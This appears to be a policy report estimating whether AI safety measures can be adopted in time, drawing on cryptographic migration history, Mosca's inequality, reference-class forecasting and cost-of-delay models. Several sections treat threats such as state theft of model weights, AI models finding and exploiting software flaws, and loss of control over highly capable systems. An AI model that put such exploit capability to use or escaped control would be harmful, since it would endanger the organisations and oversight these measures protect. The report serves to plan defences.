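The adaptation buffer also can't be measured without the withheld dates. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but the public heard nothing until 2 December.

### Migration time

In their 5 December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were bringing the migration of their own systems forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. The post-quantum standards had not changed since the summer, but the companies were now willing to postpone more of their other work. Part of any planned *y* therefore depends on priorities, and an organisation can reduce that part quickly once it believes the threat is real.

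Nobody has completed these plans. The companies also have advantages that most organisations lack, including large engineering teams and control over much of their own software. Their target covers only their own systems, so a customer whose old mail server connects to those systems will still have to upgrade that server.

The published federal deadlines are years later. The table shows the time left until each date, counted from 5 December 2026. The last column applies Mosca's rule in reverse. It adds a five-year shelf life to each completion date to find the earliest an attack could arrive without exposing anything still meant to be secret. Signatures checked on connection have no shelf life, so their date stays the same.

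| Plan | Completion | Years left | Earliest harmless arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | Mid-2027 | 0.6 | Mid-2032 |
| Google's recommended date | End of 2029 | 3.1 | End of 2034 |
| Sensitive federal systems, key exchange | End of 2030 | 4.1 | End of 2035 |
| Sensitive federal systems, signatures | End of 2031 | 5.1 | End of 2031 |
| Other federal systems | End of 2035 | 9.1 | End of 2040 |

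Even the fastest of these plans would expose some data that must stay secret for five years if the attack became usable in 2030. The slowest is safe for such data only if 256-bit curves, or whatever the affected methods are, remain secure until 2040. Officials who have seen the findings evidently doubt that these dates are early enough. According to Soghoian, NIST announced on 3 December that it would soon replace its 37-day-old timetable with a more aggressive one.

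A shorter deadline doesn't give agencies the experts and inventories that the GAO found they lacked. Soghoian compares the likely result to the Y2K repairs, when programmers worldwide had to fix software that stored years as two digits, but without the years of planning and testing. He expects a rushed migration to cost more and to take important systems offline.

Systems that cannot yet use post-quantum methods may have a quicker partial remedy. The NSA's guidance accepts 3,072-bit RSA or the larger P-384 curve as a stopgap for them. If the weakness is confined to 256-bit curves, switching to either would help immediately, and most software already supports both. Neither would stay secure for long against a large quantum computer, so the shortest useful *y* depends on which attack arrives first. Because only a few people know what the attack is, everyone else has to choose a stopgap without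 knowing whether it works. Valsorda recommends these options only where post-quantum methods are unavailable, because attacks tend to improve.

The news also changes the order of work. Most organisations planned to replace key exchange first and signatures later, because no quantum computer that could forge a signature exists yet. Executive Order 14412 takes the same approach, setting the deadline for signatures a year after the one for key exchange. An attack that runs on ordinary computers could make forgery possible much sooner, and Valsorda now treats signatures as urgent too. The public web has barely begun to replace them.

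### Shelf life and exposure time

The discoveries increased the share of secrets that may be exposed while they still need protection, though they did not change how long that protection must last. The NSA warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If 256-bit curves are weak, that information includes traffic recorded years ago, which moving migration deadlines forward cannot protect. Connections that already used post-quantum key exchange should be safe, since it protects them even if the elliptic curve used alongside it fails.

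Equipment with built-in cryptography has the same problem. The NSA warned that buying it without post-quantum protection could leave lasting vulnerabilities and force owners into costly replacements. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency thinks some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Changing a purchase order now takes far less time than replacing equipment already in service.

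## Does the cryptographic record apply to AI safety?

Most AI safety measures have nothing to do with encryption, so anyone who uses the history of SHA-1 to predict how long they will take is arguing by analogy:

1. Institutions took many years to abandon cryptographic methods after experts had warned about them.
2. AI safety measures resemble those migrations in the features that caused the delay.
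3. AI safety measures will therefore probably take many years as well.

The first premise holds for the best-documented cases, in which browsers stopped using the weak cryptography 12 to 18 years after the warning. The second is harder to defend, because "AI safety measures" covers very different kinds of work. Cryptographic migrations were slow when systems had to change together, when nobody could update old equipment, or when owners didn't know what they were running. A hospital replacing insecure software may have all of these problems, while a company adding a filter to its own chatbot has hardly any.

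### The case for using past durations

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, so asking them is not a reliable substitute for the record. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) called this tendency the planning fallacy. People think through the steps of their own project and pay little attention to how similar projects turned out. A building project, for example, can be delayed by late deliveries, strikes or bad weather. Each setback may be unlikely, but with ten independent ones, each with a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 65 percent.

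Kahneman once made the same mistake. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells his story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that they needed 18 to 30 months to finish. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same point. The expert answered that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

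Reference-class forecasting turns the colleague's question into a method. The forecaster collects similar past projects, works out the spread of their outcomes, and places the new project within it. The planner's own estimate still counts, but only as far as such estimates have proved reliable. A simple formula for this is

forecast = class average + *r* × (planner's estimate − class average)

where *r* runs from 0, if past estimates were worthless, to 1, if they were always right. Suppose an agency expects to retire a vulnerable method in 4 years, similar cases took 14 on average, and *r* is 0.3. The forecast is then 11 years.

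Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 studies of the method, most of them about the cost of construction projects. The results were generally favourable. For example, the method improved cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey. It was of little help to Iceland's road agency, whose forecasts were already good. In one comparison, it beat other methods only when the past projects closely resembled the new one.

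The review also describes "uniqueness bias", the habit of dismissing past cases because one's own project is different. People who reject the cryptographic record simply because AI is new may be showing this bias. But even Flyvbjerg, who did the most to bring the method into use, concedes that the right class of past cases is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that past cases can't predict an outcome more extreme than any of them.

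### Which past cases are similar enough?

Any project belongs to several classes of similar projects, and forecasts based on different classes can vary widely. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who described this problem in 1949. An AI company planning a new safeguard could compare it with the cryptographic methods that browsers took 12 to 18 years to abandon, or with post-quantum key exchange, which went from 2 percent of Cloudflare's traffic to more than half in under two years. Choosing a narrower class can make the cases more alike, but may leave only two or three of them.

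The measured length of a migration also depends on the start date. In *Enterprise Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Campbell (2025) counts from 2010 and finds that the migration away from SHA-1 took about seven years. Counting from the 2005 warning gives twelve.

Planners of fusion power plants have a similar difficulty, since nobody has built one. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a proposal to compare these plants with other projects that are similarly new and complex. Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing overruns instead of totals. The length of a project depends on the work involved, but the percentage by which it overruns depends more on how realistically people plan, which varies less from field to field.

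Delays in cryptography and AI regulation can be roughly compared as a share of the time originally allowed. NIST gave federal agencies about five years to stop signing with SHA-1 and 1024-bit RSA, then allowed three more, an overrun of about 60 percent. The EU AI Act originally gave companies two years from its entry into force to meet the duties for high-risk uses, and the Commission's proposed postponement would add 16 months, or 67 percent. Microsoft, which could enforce its own deadline, finished phasing out SHA-1 about four months late on a plan of just over three years, an overrun of roughly 10 percent.

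The plan for SL5, the level of security meant to keep out the most capable states, allows about two to four years from March 2026. If it overran by 60 percent, it would finish between the spring of 2029 and the summer of 2032. A handful of cases is too few for a serious forecast, but this use of the record doesn't assume that data centres are similar to hash functions.

Pessimistic forecasts can also do harm. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, in which reference-class forecasting ruled out some bad projects but also some that would have been worth building. A government that expected every AI safety measure to take 14 years could likewise abandon measures it would have finished in time.

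### Companies that control their own systems

The few companies that train the leading AI models can change those models without asking anyone else, so the history of the web, where millions of people own separate sites, is a poor guide to how long such changes take. Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced their weapons safeguards within 20 months, and the work itself probably took less time.

But many of the people and organisations that AI could harm depend on systems the companies don't control. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restricting what companies release gains a few months at most, because open-weight models are close behind. After that, protection depends on what they call resilience, meaning how well schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies can withstand an attack and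 recover from it. Building resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and many organisations to do the work. Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government is bad at this, which makes restrictions on a few companies more tempting. Attackers can move faster because they can use a new model without first changing how a large organisation works.

The essay also gives a more hopeful precedent. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited because they had the same tools and better access to their own systems. The early internet was much less secure, and for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. The precedent is more encouraging for software companies, which employ people who can use such tools, than for a small hospital that depends on its suppliers for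 software fixes.

### Problems without a known solution

SHA-2 was available before researchers announced a serious attack on SHA-1. Some problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their operators intend, have no solution ready to adopt. In those cases, *y* includes the time needed to find a solution, which the SHA-1 figures leave out.

Post-quantum cryptography is a closer comparison, because NIST spent eight years choosing and standardising the replacements. Candidates can also fail late in the process, as HAWK did. This signature method had reached the third round of a NIST evaluation when its designers withdrew it in July 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model found an attack. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, written for the security company Entrust, Wetmore (2026) takes the withdrawal as a sign that the evaluation works. That is fair, but any company that had already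 built HAWK into its products would have to replace it.

Even eight years may be too short for alignment, since NIST could at least state precisely what a replacement had to do. Predicting when alignment will be solved is probably more like predicting the date of a cure for leukaemia, which Kahneman and Tversky used as an example of a forecast with almost no relevant record behind it.

Experts disagree about how much of the problem is unsolved. The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper thinks it is more likely than not that people are already good enough at alignment. He sees greater danger in reckless or malicious users and weak institutions, and points out that nuclear weapons do what their owners want and are still dangerous. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who replied to the essay, expects future AI to be much harder to align than today's. He compares the situation to research on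 dangerous viruses, where some people have to invent safer laboratories and others have to persuade scientists to use them.

If Byrnes is right, *y* is the research time plus the adoption time, and the cryptographic record can help estimate only the adoption time. Adoption is most of the work if Casper is right, but he also expects the struggle for AI safety never to end. Planners would therefore have to choose what level of protection counts as complete before they could use Mosca's rule.

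### Failures that experts dispute

Cryptographers can usually determine whether an attack works. *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) reports that Anthropic released code to verify its attack on HAWK and that HAWK's designers confirmed the result.

Evidence about AI safety is rarely so clear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

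Such disputes probably do more to delay the decision to act than to slow the work that follows. Mosca's *y* starts with the decision, but the 12 to 18 years start with the warning, so they include the time people spent arguing about whether to act. Those arguments could last longer for AI, since there may never be a demonstration as conclusive as a SHA-1 collision. Experts may also disagree about whether an AI safeguard is adequate, and so about when the work is complete, whereas anyone can test whether a browser still accepts SHA-1.

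Still, proof was less effective in cryptography than this contrast implies. Browsers kept accepting MD5 for ten years after researchers published collisions. In December 2026, the US government and several technology companies urged everyone to migrate because of weaknesses that outsiders couldn't check. Some AI capabilities are also easy to verify. For example, testers can run an AI-written exploit and see whether it takes control of its target.

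### Was the delay partly reasonable?

It isn't clear that abandoning SHA-1 earlier would have been worth the effort and expense. Attacks stayed so expensive that Chrome had dropped SHA-1 before anyone publicly produced a collision. Campbell observes in a 2025 paper that dropping an old method gives no immediate benefit to the people who pay for the change. Website owners who waited until 2016 to replace SHA-1 saved some trouble and, as far as anyone knows, were not harmed by the delay.

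If the delay was partly a choice, institutions facing an urgent threat need less time than the record shows. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, moved their own post-quantum migrations much earlier once they had found the weaknesses. So 12 years is probably too long an estimate for an AI safety measure that people believe they need immediately.

This defence of waiting is weaker for MD5, which browsers still accepted after researchers had used it to forge a certificate. The defence also depends on attacks staying expensive, and AI is making hacking cheaper. Campbell (2026) collects figures that Anthropic published about Mythos in *Mythos-Class Frontier Models and PQC Migration*. A search of about a thousand runs, which found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, cost under $20,000. Turning a known flaw into a working attack cost under $2,000. Campbell infers that the cost of an exploit has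 fallen roughly tenfold, but he calls this an economic signal, not a controlled comparison.

Campbell adds that organisations that migrate late may face more attacks than before, because attackers can concentrate on the old systems that remain as others move to safer ones. Being late is more dangerous when attacks are cheap. A website owner who was late to leave SHA-1 ran little extra risk, because collisions were still so expensive.

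### Will AI speed up the work?

AI might also help defenders finish sooner. Campbell projects that with AI, organisations could move their most exposed systems to post-quantum cryptography in 2 to 4 years, and compares this with 5 to 10 years for a small organisation and 12 to 15 or more for a large one. The comparison exaggerates the effect of AI, because the longer figures cover all of an organisation's systems.

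Those longer figures are also estimates. The one for large organisations matches the figure in Campbell's 2025 paper. Campbell describes his method as a structured expert synthesis and estimates 5 to 7 years for small organisations. The past migrations he cites were shorter, at about five years for AES, seven for SHA-1, and three to five for TLS 1.3. He lengthened his estimates because post-quantum methods need larger keys and affect many more devices.

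In the 2026 projection, staff run the migration with the help of AI, in a reorganised programme with several stages under way at once. The table shows what Campbell expects at each stage and how strong he considers the evidence.

| Stage | What AI speeds up | What stays slow | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the cryptography in use | Searching code, from 6–18 months to days | An official must still approve the list | Strongest |
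| Planning | Mapping which systems depend on which | Decisions about acceptable risk | Moderate |
| Making the changes | Drafting code for many systems at once | Testing capacity, internal approvals, suppliers' releases | Weakest |
| Validation | Writing tests and analysing failures | Specialist security tests and official certification | Moderate |
| Monitoring afterwards | No saving of time | Continues indefinitely | None needed |

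He says AI cannot shorten an organisation's approval cycles, the timetables of regulators and certifiers, or the replacement of hardware that has cryptography built in. When he wrote, no large organisation had completed a post-quantum migration with help from a leading AI model, so all the estimated savings are inferred from models' performance on other software tasks.

Campbell bases the lower end of the two-to-four-year range on what Mythos had already done, rather than on a sum of the stages. He bases the upper end, which he calls generous, on how long defenders might keep their advantage before open-weight models catch up. The upper end therefore estimates the time available, *z* + *b*, and not the time needed, *y*. It may be a good reason to give the most exposed systems four years at most, but it isn't evidence that organisations can meet that deadline.

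Ivezic (2026), in *How Much Can AI Help With PQC Migration?*, replies to a later version of the paper, in which Campbell assigns eight years of a migration to work that AI can compress and two years to work that it can't. Ivezic, a consultant who has led such programmes, thinks the proportions are nearly the reverse. If the two kinds of work are done in sequence and AI makes the compressible part ten times faster, a ten-year migration shrinks to 2.8 years with Campbell's split, but only to 8.2 years with the reverse split.

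Ivezic's own breakdown explains the difference:

- Getting approval and a budget takes 3 to 12 months before any technical work begins.
- Finding the cryptography takes 12 to 24 months. The analysis that AI can speed up is only two to four months of this. The rest goes on getting access, for instance from a payments division in the middle of an audit, or a factory that needs four months to check that the scanning tool won't disturb its machines.
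- Changing thousands of systems takes 3 to 7 years. AI can draft a change in minutes, but the change then waits for review, a test environment and a date when staff can install it. Some changes can't start until a supplier releases new software.

In the programmes Ivezic has seen, AI could speed up perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the effort. Much of that work runs alongside slower tasks, so finishing it early saves money but brings the end date forward by only months. These proportions are Ivezic's own illustrations, not published measurements, and Ivezic has an interest in migrations staying long because he sells consulting on them. But most of the gaps the GAO found at federal agencies were in the kind of institutional work Ivezic describes.

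Project Glasswing partly tests the disagreement. AI made finding software flaws much faster, but repairs lagged far behind except where organisations fixed their own code. Campbell's split may therefore suit a company that controls its software, while Ivezic's seems closer for a hospital or government department that depends on suppliers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's migrations could provide better evidence in 2027.

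Campbell and Ivezic both want organisations to start migrating now. Ivezic worries that executives will see the figure of two to four years, overlook that it covers only the most exposed systems, and put off migrating until 2028. Campbell warns that if defenders don't use AI in their migrations, AI will speed up only the attacks.

### Which measures does the record fit?

The cryptographic record applies best when many separate owners have to replace things they already use, and one owner who doesn't can leave others exposed. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a good example. Replacing insecure control systems in water companies and power stations is similar, but old hardware adds further delay.

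For new laws and SL5, the cryptographic record's overruns and causes of delay are more useful than its total times. The 12 to 18 years is too long an estimate for changes one company can make alone and too short for problems nobody yet knows how to solve, so no single correction would fix both.

| Measure | Fit | Reason | Likely error in using 12 to 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing insecure software and equipment across many organisations | Good | Many owners, old hardware, reliance on suppliers | Too long if the threat is urgent and owners have money |
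| DNA screening by every supplier | Good | Protection depends on the last supplier to join | Too short, since 20 years have already passed |
| Legal duties that depend on technical standards | Partial | The same wait for standards, but a legislature sets the date | Too long for most duties |
| SL5 security | Partial | Slow hardware and buildings, plus unsolved research problems | Unclear |
| Filters and access rules at one AI company | Poor | One owner, who can withdraw the old version | Much too long |
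| Aligning systems far more capable than today's | Poor | No agreed solution to adopt | Unknown, possibly too short |

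## What does the comparison show when the times are uncertain?

The cryptographic record and the trends in AI capability provide only ranges for the times in Mosca's inequality. A planner who uses the average of each range can calculate that there is time to spare and still have a one-in-three chance of adopting safety measures too late.

### The chance of being late

When the times are uncertain, the useful number is the probability that *x* + *y* exceeds *z*. To calculate it, a planner lists the possible values of *y* and *z* and gives each one a probability. If the two times are independent, so that learning one says nothing about the other, then

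P(late) = Σ P(*y*) × P(*z* < *x* + *y*)

where the sum runs over every possible value of *y*.

Suppose a safety measure will take 1, 3 or 8 years, with probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 percent. The capability it guards against will arrive in 2, 5 or 10 years, with the same probabilities. Nothing stays exposed once the work is complete, so *x* is zero. On average, the measure takes 3.9 years and the capability arrives in 5.6, which suggests 1.7 years of slack.

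| | Threat in 2 years (30%) | Threat in 5 years (40%) | Threat in 10 years (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure takes 1 year (30%) | On time: 9% | On time: 12% | On time: 9% |
| Measure takes 3 years (40%) | 1 year late: 12% | On time: 16% | On time: 12% |
| Measure takes 8 years (30%) | 6 years late: 9% | 3 years late: 12% | On time: 9% |

The measure is late in three of the nine combinations, which have a combined probability of 33 percent. This risk is not visible in the averages because early finishes offset late ones. Finishing nine years early in one case does not reduce the harm from finishing late in another.

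If everyone waits two years before starting, the one-year measure also finishes too late for the two-year threat, and the chance of being late rises to 42 percent. An exposure time, *x*, of two years has the same effect, because the formula adds *x* to *y* just as it adds the delay. In two other combinations, the delayed measure finishes exactly when the threat arrives. One more week of delay would make those late too and raise the chance to 67 percent. The chance jumps because each time has only three possible values, and it would rise gradually with a smoother spread.

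The rule therefore no longer gives a single latest start date. The date depends on how much risk the planner will accept.

| Start | Chance of being late |
|---|---|
| Six years ago | 0% |
| Three years ago | 9% |
| One year ago | 21% |
| Today | 33% |
| In two years | 42% |
| In three years | 67% |

All these figures assume that the two times are independent, which may be wrong. If fast threats always come with fast safeguards, the one-year measure is paired with the two-year threat, the three-year with the five-year, and the eight-year with the ten-year, so the chance of being late is zero. Other pairings of the same values, with the same individual probabilities, can raise that chance to 60 percent.

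Evidence supports both kinds of link. ABC News reported that Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own cryptographic migrations forward by years after their models found weaknesses, so a sudden threat can shorten *y*. But in Project Glasswing, AI found flaws much faster than volunteers could repair them, and the progress that brought the threat closer also lengthened the queue for repairs. Planners probably shouldn't count on urgency to shorten *y*, except where one organisation controls the whole job.

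### Arrival curves for quantum computers

Forecasts of quantum computers often come as probabilities, as Mosca's did in 2015, so planners can use them directly. Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, fitted smooth curves to the 2025 expert survey's estimates for 10 and 15 years. The chance of arrival within *t* years is

F(*t*) = 1 − exp(−(*t*/α)^β)

where α and β are chosen so that the curve passes through the two survey answers. The experts' higher estimates put even odds at 10.2 years, and their lower ones at 14.8.

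These curves change the result for one of the invented cases from the start of this report. Payment-card data with a shelf life of 10 years and a migration time of 2 years seemed to have three years of slack when *z* was fixed at 15 years. On Shaw's curves, a machine has a 37 to 58 percent chance of arriving within 12 years, so the card company is about as likely as not to expose the last numbers it sends under the old method.

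Under a single government deadline, the risk to data also depends heavily on how long it must stay secret. *GAUGE* calculates this risk for the 2035 limit in NIST's transition report, allowing three more years for migration. Data that must stay secret for 5 years is exposed if a machine arrives by about 2043, which the paper gives an 18 percent chance. Data that must stay secret for 30 years is exposed if one arrives by about 2068, which it gives an 83 percent chance. The 18 percent figure looks too low, since the experts in the 2025 survey gave 51 to 70 percent for arrival within 15 years. On any plausible curve, though, long-lived data is at greater risk than short-lived data.

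Planners who distrust such probabilities can use scenarios. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* calculates each network service's timing margin if the threat arrives in 5, 10 or 15 years, without claiming that any of these is likely, and reports whether the service's urgency changes between them. If a service is urgent in all three scenarios, planners can treat it as urgent without forecasting the arrival date.

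*Quantum Horizon* (2026) also varies the start date, for the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum. If their migrations start in 2026, they finish between about 2029 and 2031, well before 2035, which the study treats as an optimistic date for a quantum computer. In the study's scenarios, they finish too late only if they start around 2033 and the quantum computer arrives early. The study appeared in June, six months before AI companies disclosed weaknesses in cryptography now in use. If those weaknesses affect the networks' 256-bit curves and someone can exploit them by 2029, even migrations that start promptly may finish too late.

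### Security against state-level theft

The three comparisons below use ranges because there are no arrival curves for dangerous AI capabilities as good as those for quantum computers. Each latest start date is the arrival date minus the time needed to adopt the measure.

The first pair is the theft of a model's weights by a leading state and SL5, the security level meant to prevent it. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for a developer that is close to fully automating AI research. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI may be one or two years from building its next generation unaided. Counting those one or two years from the draft's publication puts the threat's arrival between March 2027 and the end of 2028. The adaptation buffer gives no extra time against theft.

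The task force's plan implies a *y* of two to four years, so a developer's latest start date falls between March 2023 and the end of December 2026. In the most favourable case, a developer that has not yet begun work on buildings and chips has less than a month left to start.

That case assumes the work runs to schedule. An overrun of 60 percent, like those in the cryptographic and legal records, would move the favourable start date back to October 2025. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* allows five years for research and development, which would move the start date back to the end of 2023. When RAND published the security levels in 2024, it urged companies to start investing immediately.

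Whether a developer adopts safety measures in time depends most on when AI automates research. A developer that starts now and needs four years will finish at the end of 2030, which is on time only if the companies' forecasts for automated research are at least two years too early. They could be, since OpenAI and Anthropic benefit when investors expect rapid progress, and in October models still did poorly when asked to invent a new training method. But a planner who gives even odds to a delay that long still faces about a 50 percent chance of being late.

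### Software flaws found by AI

Suppose an AI model today finds a serious flaw in open-source software that a hospital uses. OpenAI's Astra can already attack well-protected systems, and an open-weight model with the same ability will likely arrive between early January and early April 2027.

The repair involves writing a patch and installing it. Maintainers who finished a patch took two weeks on average, and organisations that installed patches took a median of 43 days, so a quick repair takes roughly two months. But most reports sent by May had no known patch at least 164 days later, so a slow repair, including installation, takes nearly seven months or more. The latest start date ranges from June 2026, if the repair is slow and the model arrives early, to the beginning of February 2027, if the repair is quick and the model arrives late.

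Whether the repair is finished in time depends on who makes it. A company that fixes and updates its own online service can finish in two weeks, before the earliest date in the range. The hospital would finish around the end of January if the maintainers respond quickly, and at the end of June at the earliest if they don't. For the hospital to finish in time in the slow case, the open model would have to trail Astra by ten months, the longest lag that British testers estimated for most of 2025.

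These dates apply only to attacks that need Astra's level of skill. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's earlier Mythos model could find and exploit flaws in almost every program its researchers tried. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, came close to that ability in September. The time left to repair the flaws GLM-5.3 can find and exploit is zero, and every copy of a program that still has one is overdue for repair.

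### A measure that needs a new law

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes regulating when developers in one country may build AI above a given capability level. One option is a legal cap on the risk of catastrophe each company may create per month. The comparison pairs this measure with the threat of losing control of a system that can do nearly everything people can. The closest available forecasts for that threat are Google DeepMind's founders' forecasts of general intelligence, which range from before 2028 to October 2029.

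The project does not estimate how long such a law would take, and the European AI Act is an imperfect substitute for an American one. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took a little over two years to go from Parliament's first version to applying, and the duties with the longest delay will take 7.3 years if the proposed postponement goes ahead. On those figures, the latest date for starting work on a law is between September 2020 and late August 2027.

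The nine months of slack in the best case depend on when a law counts as complete. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until a year after the developers' duties began. If the measure is complete only when someone can enforce it, the best-case start date moves earlier, to August 2026, which has passed. A legislature that treated the threat as an emergency might take less time than either figure, since neither comes from an emergency.

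Shane Legg forecasts a 65 percent chance of minimal AGI before 2028. If the law has to be in place before such a system arrives, and takes at least two years, the chance of being late is at least 65 percent even if work starts today.

| | Theft of weights by a state | Flaw found by AI | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measure | SL5 security | Patch, installed by users | Law capping risk |
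| Threat arrives | March 2027 to end of 2028 | January to April 2027 | End of 2027 to October 2029 |
| Time needed | 2 to 4 years, if on schedule | 2 to 7 months, or more | 2.1 to 7.3 years |
| Latest start, favourable case | End of 2026 | February 2027 | August 2027 |
| Latest start, unfavourable case | March 2023 | June 2026 | September 2020 |
| What changes the verdict | When AI automates research | Who makes the repair | When the law counts as complete |

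The favourable cases combine the fastest safeguard with the slowest threat. If both times fall at the midpoint of their ranges, work on all three measures should have started already.

### The costs of acting early and late

The inequality shows whether a safety measure will be late, but the decision about what to do also depends on money and harm, which the inequality leaves out. In the illustration, a two-year delay raises the chance of being late by only nine percentage points, but it also lengthens the wait in the cases that were already late. The average lateness, counting on-time cases as zero, grows from about 1.0 to 1.8 years, an increase of 0.75 years before rounding. Suppose the delay saves $3 million. If each year without protection costs $10 million, the delay adds $7.5 million in expected harm, so starting today is cheaper. If each year costs $2 million, the added harm is $1.5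 million and waiting is cheaper, even though the inequality is the same in both cases.

Acting early also risks choosing the wrong safeguard, as any early adopter of the HAWK signature method would have found. The risk is probably larger for AI, because people often design a measure before they have seen the capability it must stop.

Shaw tries to estimate the cost of each year of delay. For data that an attacker might record now and decrypt later, the yearly cost is the value of the new data sent each year, times the share an attacker can record, times the chance that a quantum computer arrives while the data is still sensitive. The calculation excludes data that an ordinary thief is likely to steal first, since a quantum computer adds nothing to that loss.

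One example is software for national identity systems, in which enrolment centres send files that must stay secret for 50 years. Delaying work on these files costs $10,000 a year because of ordinary theft. The quantum threat adds about $800,000, which moves the files from sixth place to first in the order of work. In a banking system whose records last 5 to 15 years, the quantum threat does not change the order.

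The value of the data and the amount of new data each year account for 73 to 91 percent of the uncertainty in these costs, while the arrival date accounts for 3 to 17 percent. An organisation may therefore learn more from examining its own records than from another forecast of *z*. Shaw took the inputs from public documents, and no record of real losses confirms the results. An earlier draft overstated the possible loss from the enrolment files about tenfold.

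The same method can be used to order jobs that compete for one team. The team divides each job's yearly cost of delay by the time the job takes, and starts with the job that has the highest result. Suppose a one-month repair costs $100,000 for each year of delay, and a one-year migration costs $600,000. Doing the repair first costs about $50,000 less in total, even though the migration has the higher cost of delay, because the repair delays the migration by only a month. The ordering is approximate when a threat grows with time, as the quantum threat does.

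### When a small chance is enough

In spring 2026, after two papers had sharply reduced the size of the quantum computer needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography, Valsorda argued that planners should act unless they can be sure no such machine will exist in 2030, rather than wait until one is likely. Credible specialists say one might exist by then, and he does not see how a non-specialist could reasonably put the chance below 1 percent. Even if such a machine would probably not be built in anyone's lifetime, users expect much better than even odds of being secure.

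His standard is very strict. Cryptographers usually aim to keep an attacker's chance of success to about one in four billion. Valsorda recalls a reviewer who objected to one in 537 million, and thinks the reviewer was right. A 1 percent chance that the whole method fails is far higher than either.

But this reasoning seems to justify preparing for everything. Few people can rule out a 1 percent chance of an asteroid warning, a new pandemic or a flaw in any particular piece of software. An organisation that tried to prepare for every such possibility would not have enough staff to finish preparing for any of them.

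The argument still holds when it includes costs. Acting is worthwhile when the chance that it prevents the harm is greater than the cost of acting divided by the size of the harm. If that chance is 1 percent, the harm has to be more than 100 times the cost. Replacing the encryption that protects a bank's customers may well meet this condition, but many other precautions don't. *GAUGE* similarly finds that the best policy is to migrate once the probability of arrival crosses a threshold.

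Valsorda weighs drawbacks in this way himself. Some guidance recommends doubling the key length of traditional ciphers from 128 to 256 bits, because a quantum computer can search for a key faster than an ordinary computer can. He rejects this as unnecessary. A search lasting about a decade would need a quantum circuit of around 2^106 logical gates, and he knows of no progress towards reducing that number. Longer keys would also complicate products and slow the migrations that matter.

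Valsorda's view of signatures shows that a protection can take too much time to be worth adopting, even when the danger is real. He opposes signing with both an old and a new method in most systems, because agreeing on the combined formats would take time needed for the migration. He makes an exception for systems that already handle several signatures, where the protection takes little extra work. Nobody can be sure that the new method, ML-DSA, will stay secure until 2030, given the theoretical lattice attack reported in ABC News' *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026), but Valsorda accepts that risk because he thinks guarding against it would take too long.

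For AI, the main difficulty is usually estimating how much safety work reduces the risk, not how likely a catastrophe is. Gan collects estimates of the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which range from 5 or 10 percent, the medians in surveys of AI researchers, to the AI Futures Project's 75 percent for a fast transition. These estimates cover different periods, but all are far above 1 percent. Engineers know that post-quantum encryption will stop a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm, but nobody knows how much danger a year of AI safety research removes.

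### When nobody knows how well safety research works

In Gan's model of a single AI company, the regulator does not yet know how productive safety research is. It still has to promise both a ceiling on the monthly danger and a limit on delay that keeps the company ahead of its rival. A promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds at every level of productivity the regulator cannot rule out.

The 18 months of full-speed development run from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost all mental work. The company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The monthly danger is

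(danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−*S*)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Every 0.69 added to *S* halves the danger.

The AI Futures Project judged that a full-speed transition carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and that a regime of outside risk assessment would reduce this to about 40 percent. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to produce the same reduction, a month of safety research with its usual 5 percent of computing power must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. Giving safety research all the computing power increases its share 20 times but speeds up learning only about 2.7 times.

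These figures give a minimum of 17.2 months. If productivity falls to 57 percent of the fitted value (17.2/30), the minimum rises to the full 30 months available. If productivity is any lower, no allocation of computing power is enough to keep both promises.

To leave room for building the new models, Gan proposes that the company spend the first 12 months entirely on safety and then follow its normal development schedule a year late. Its computing power will have quadrupled by then, so development that would have taken half of it a year earlier takes only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. Between 57 and 69 percent, the model does not show whether any plan works.

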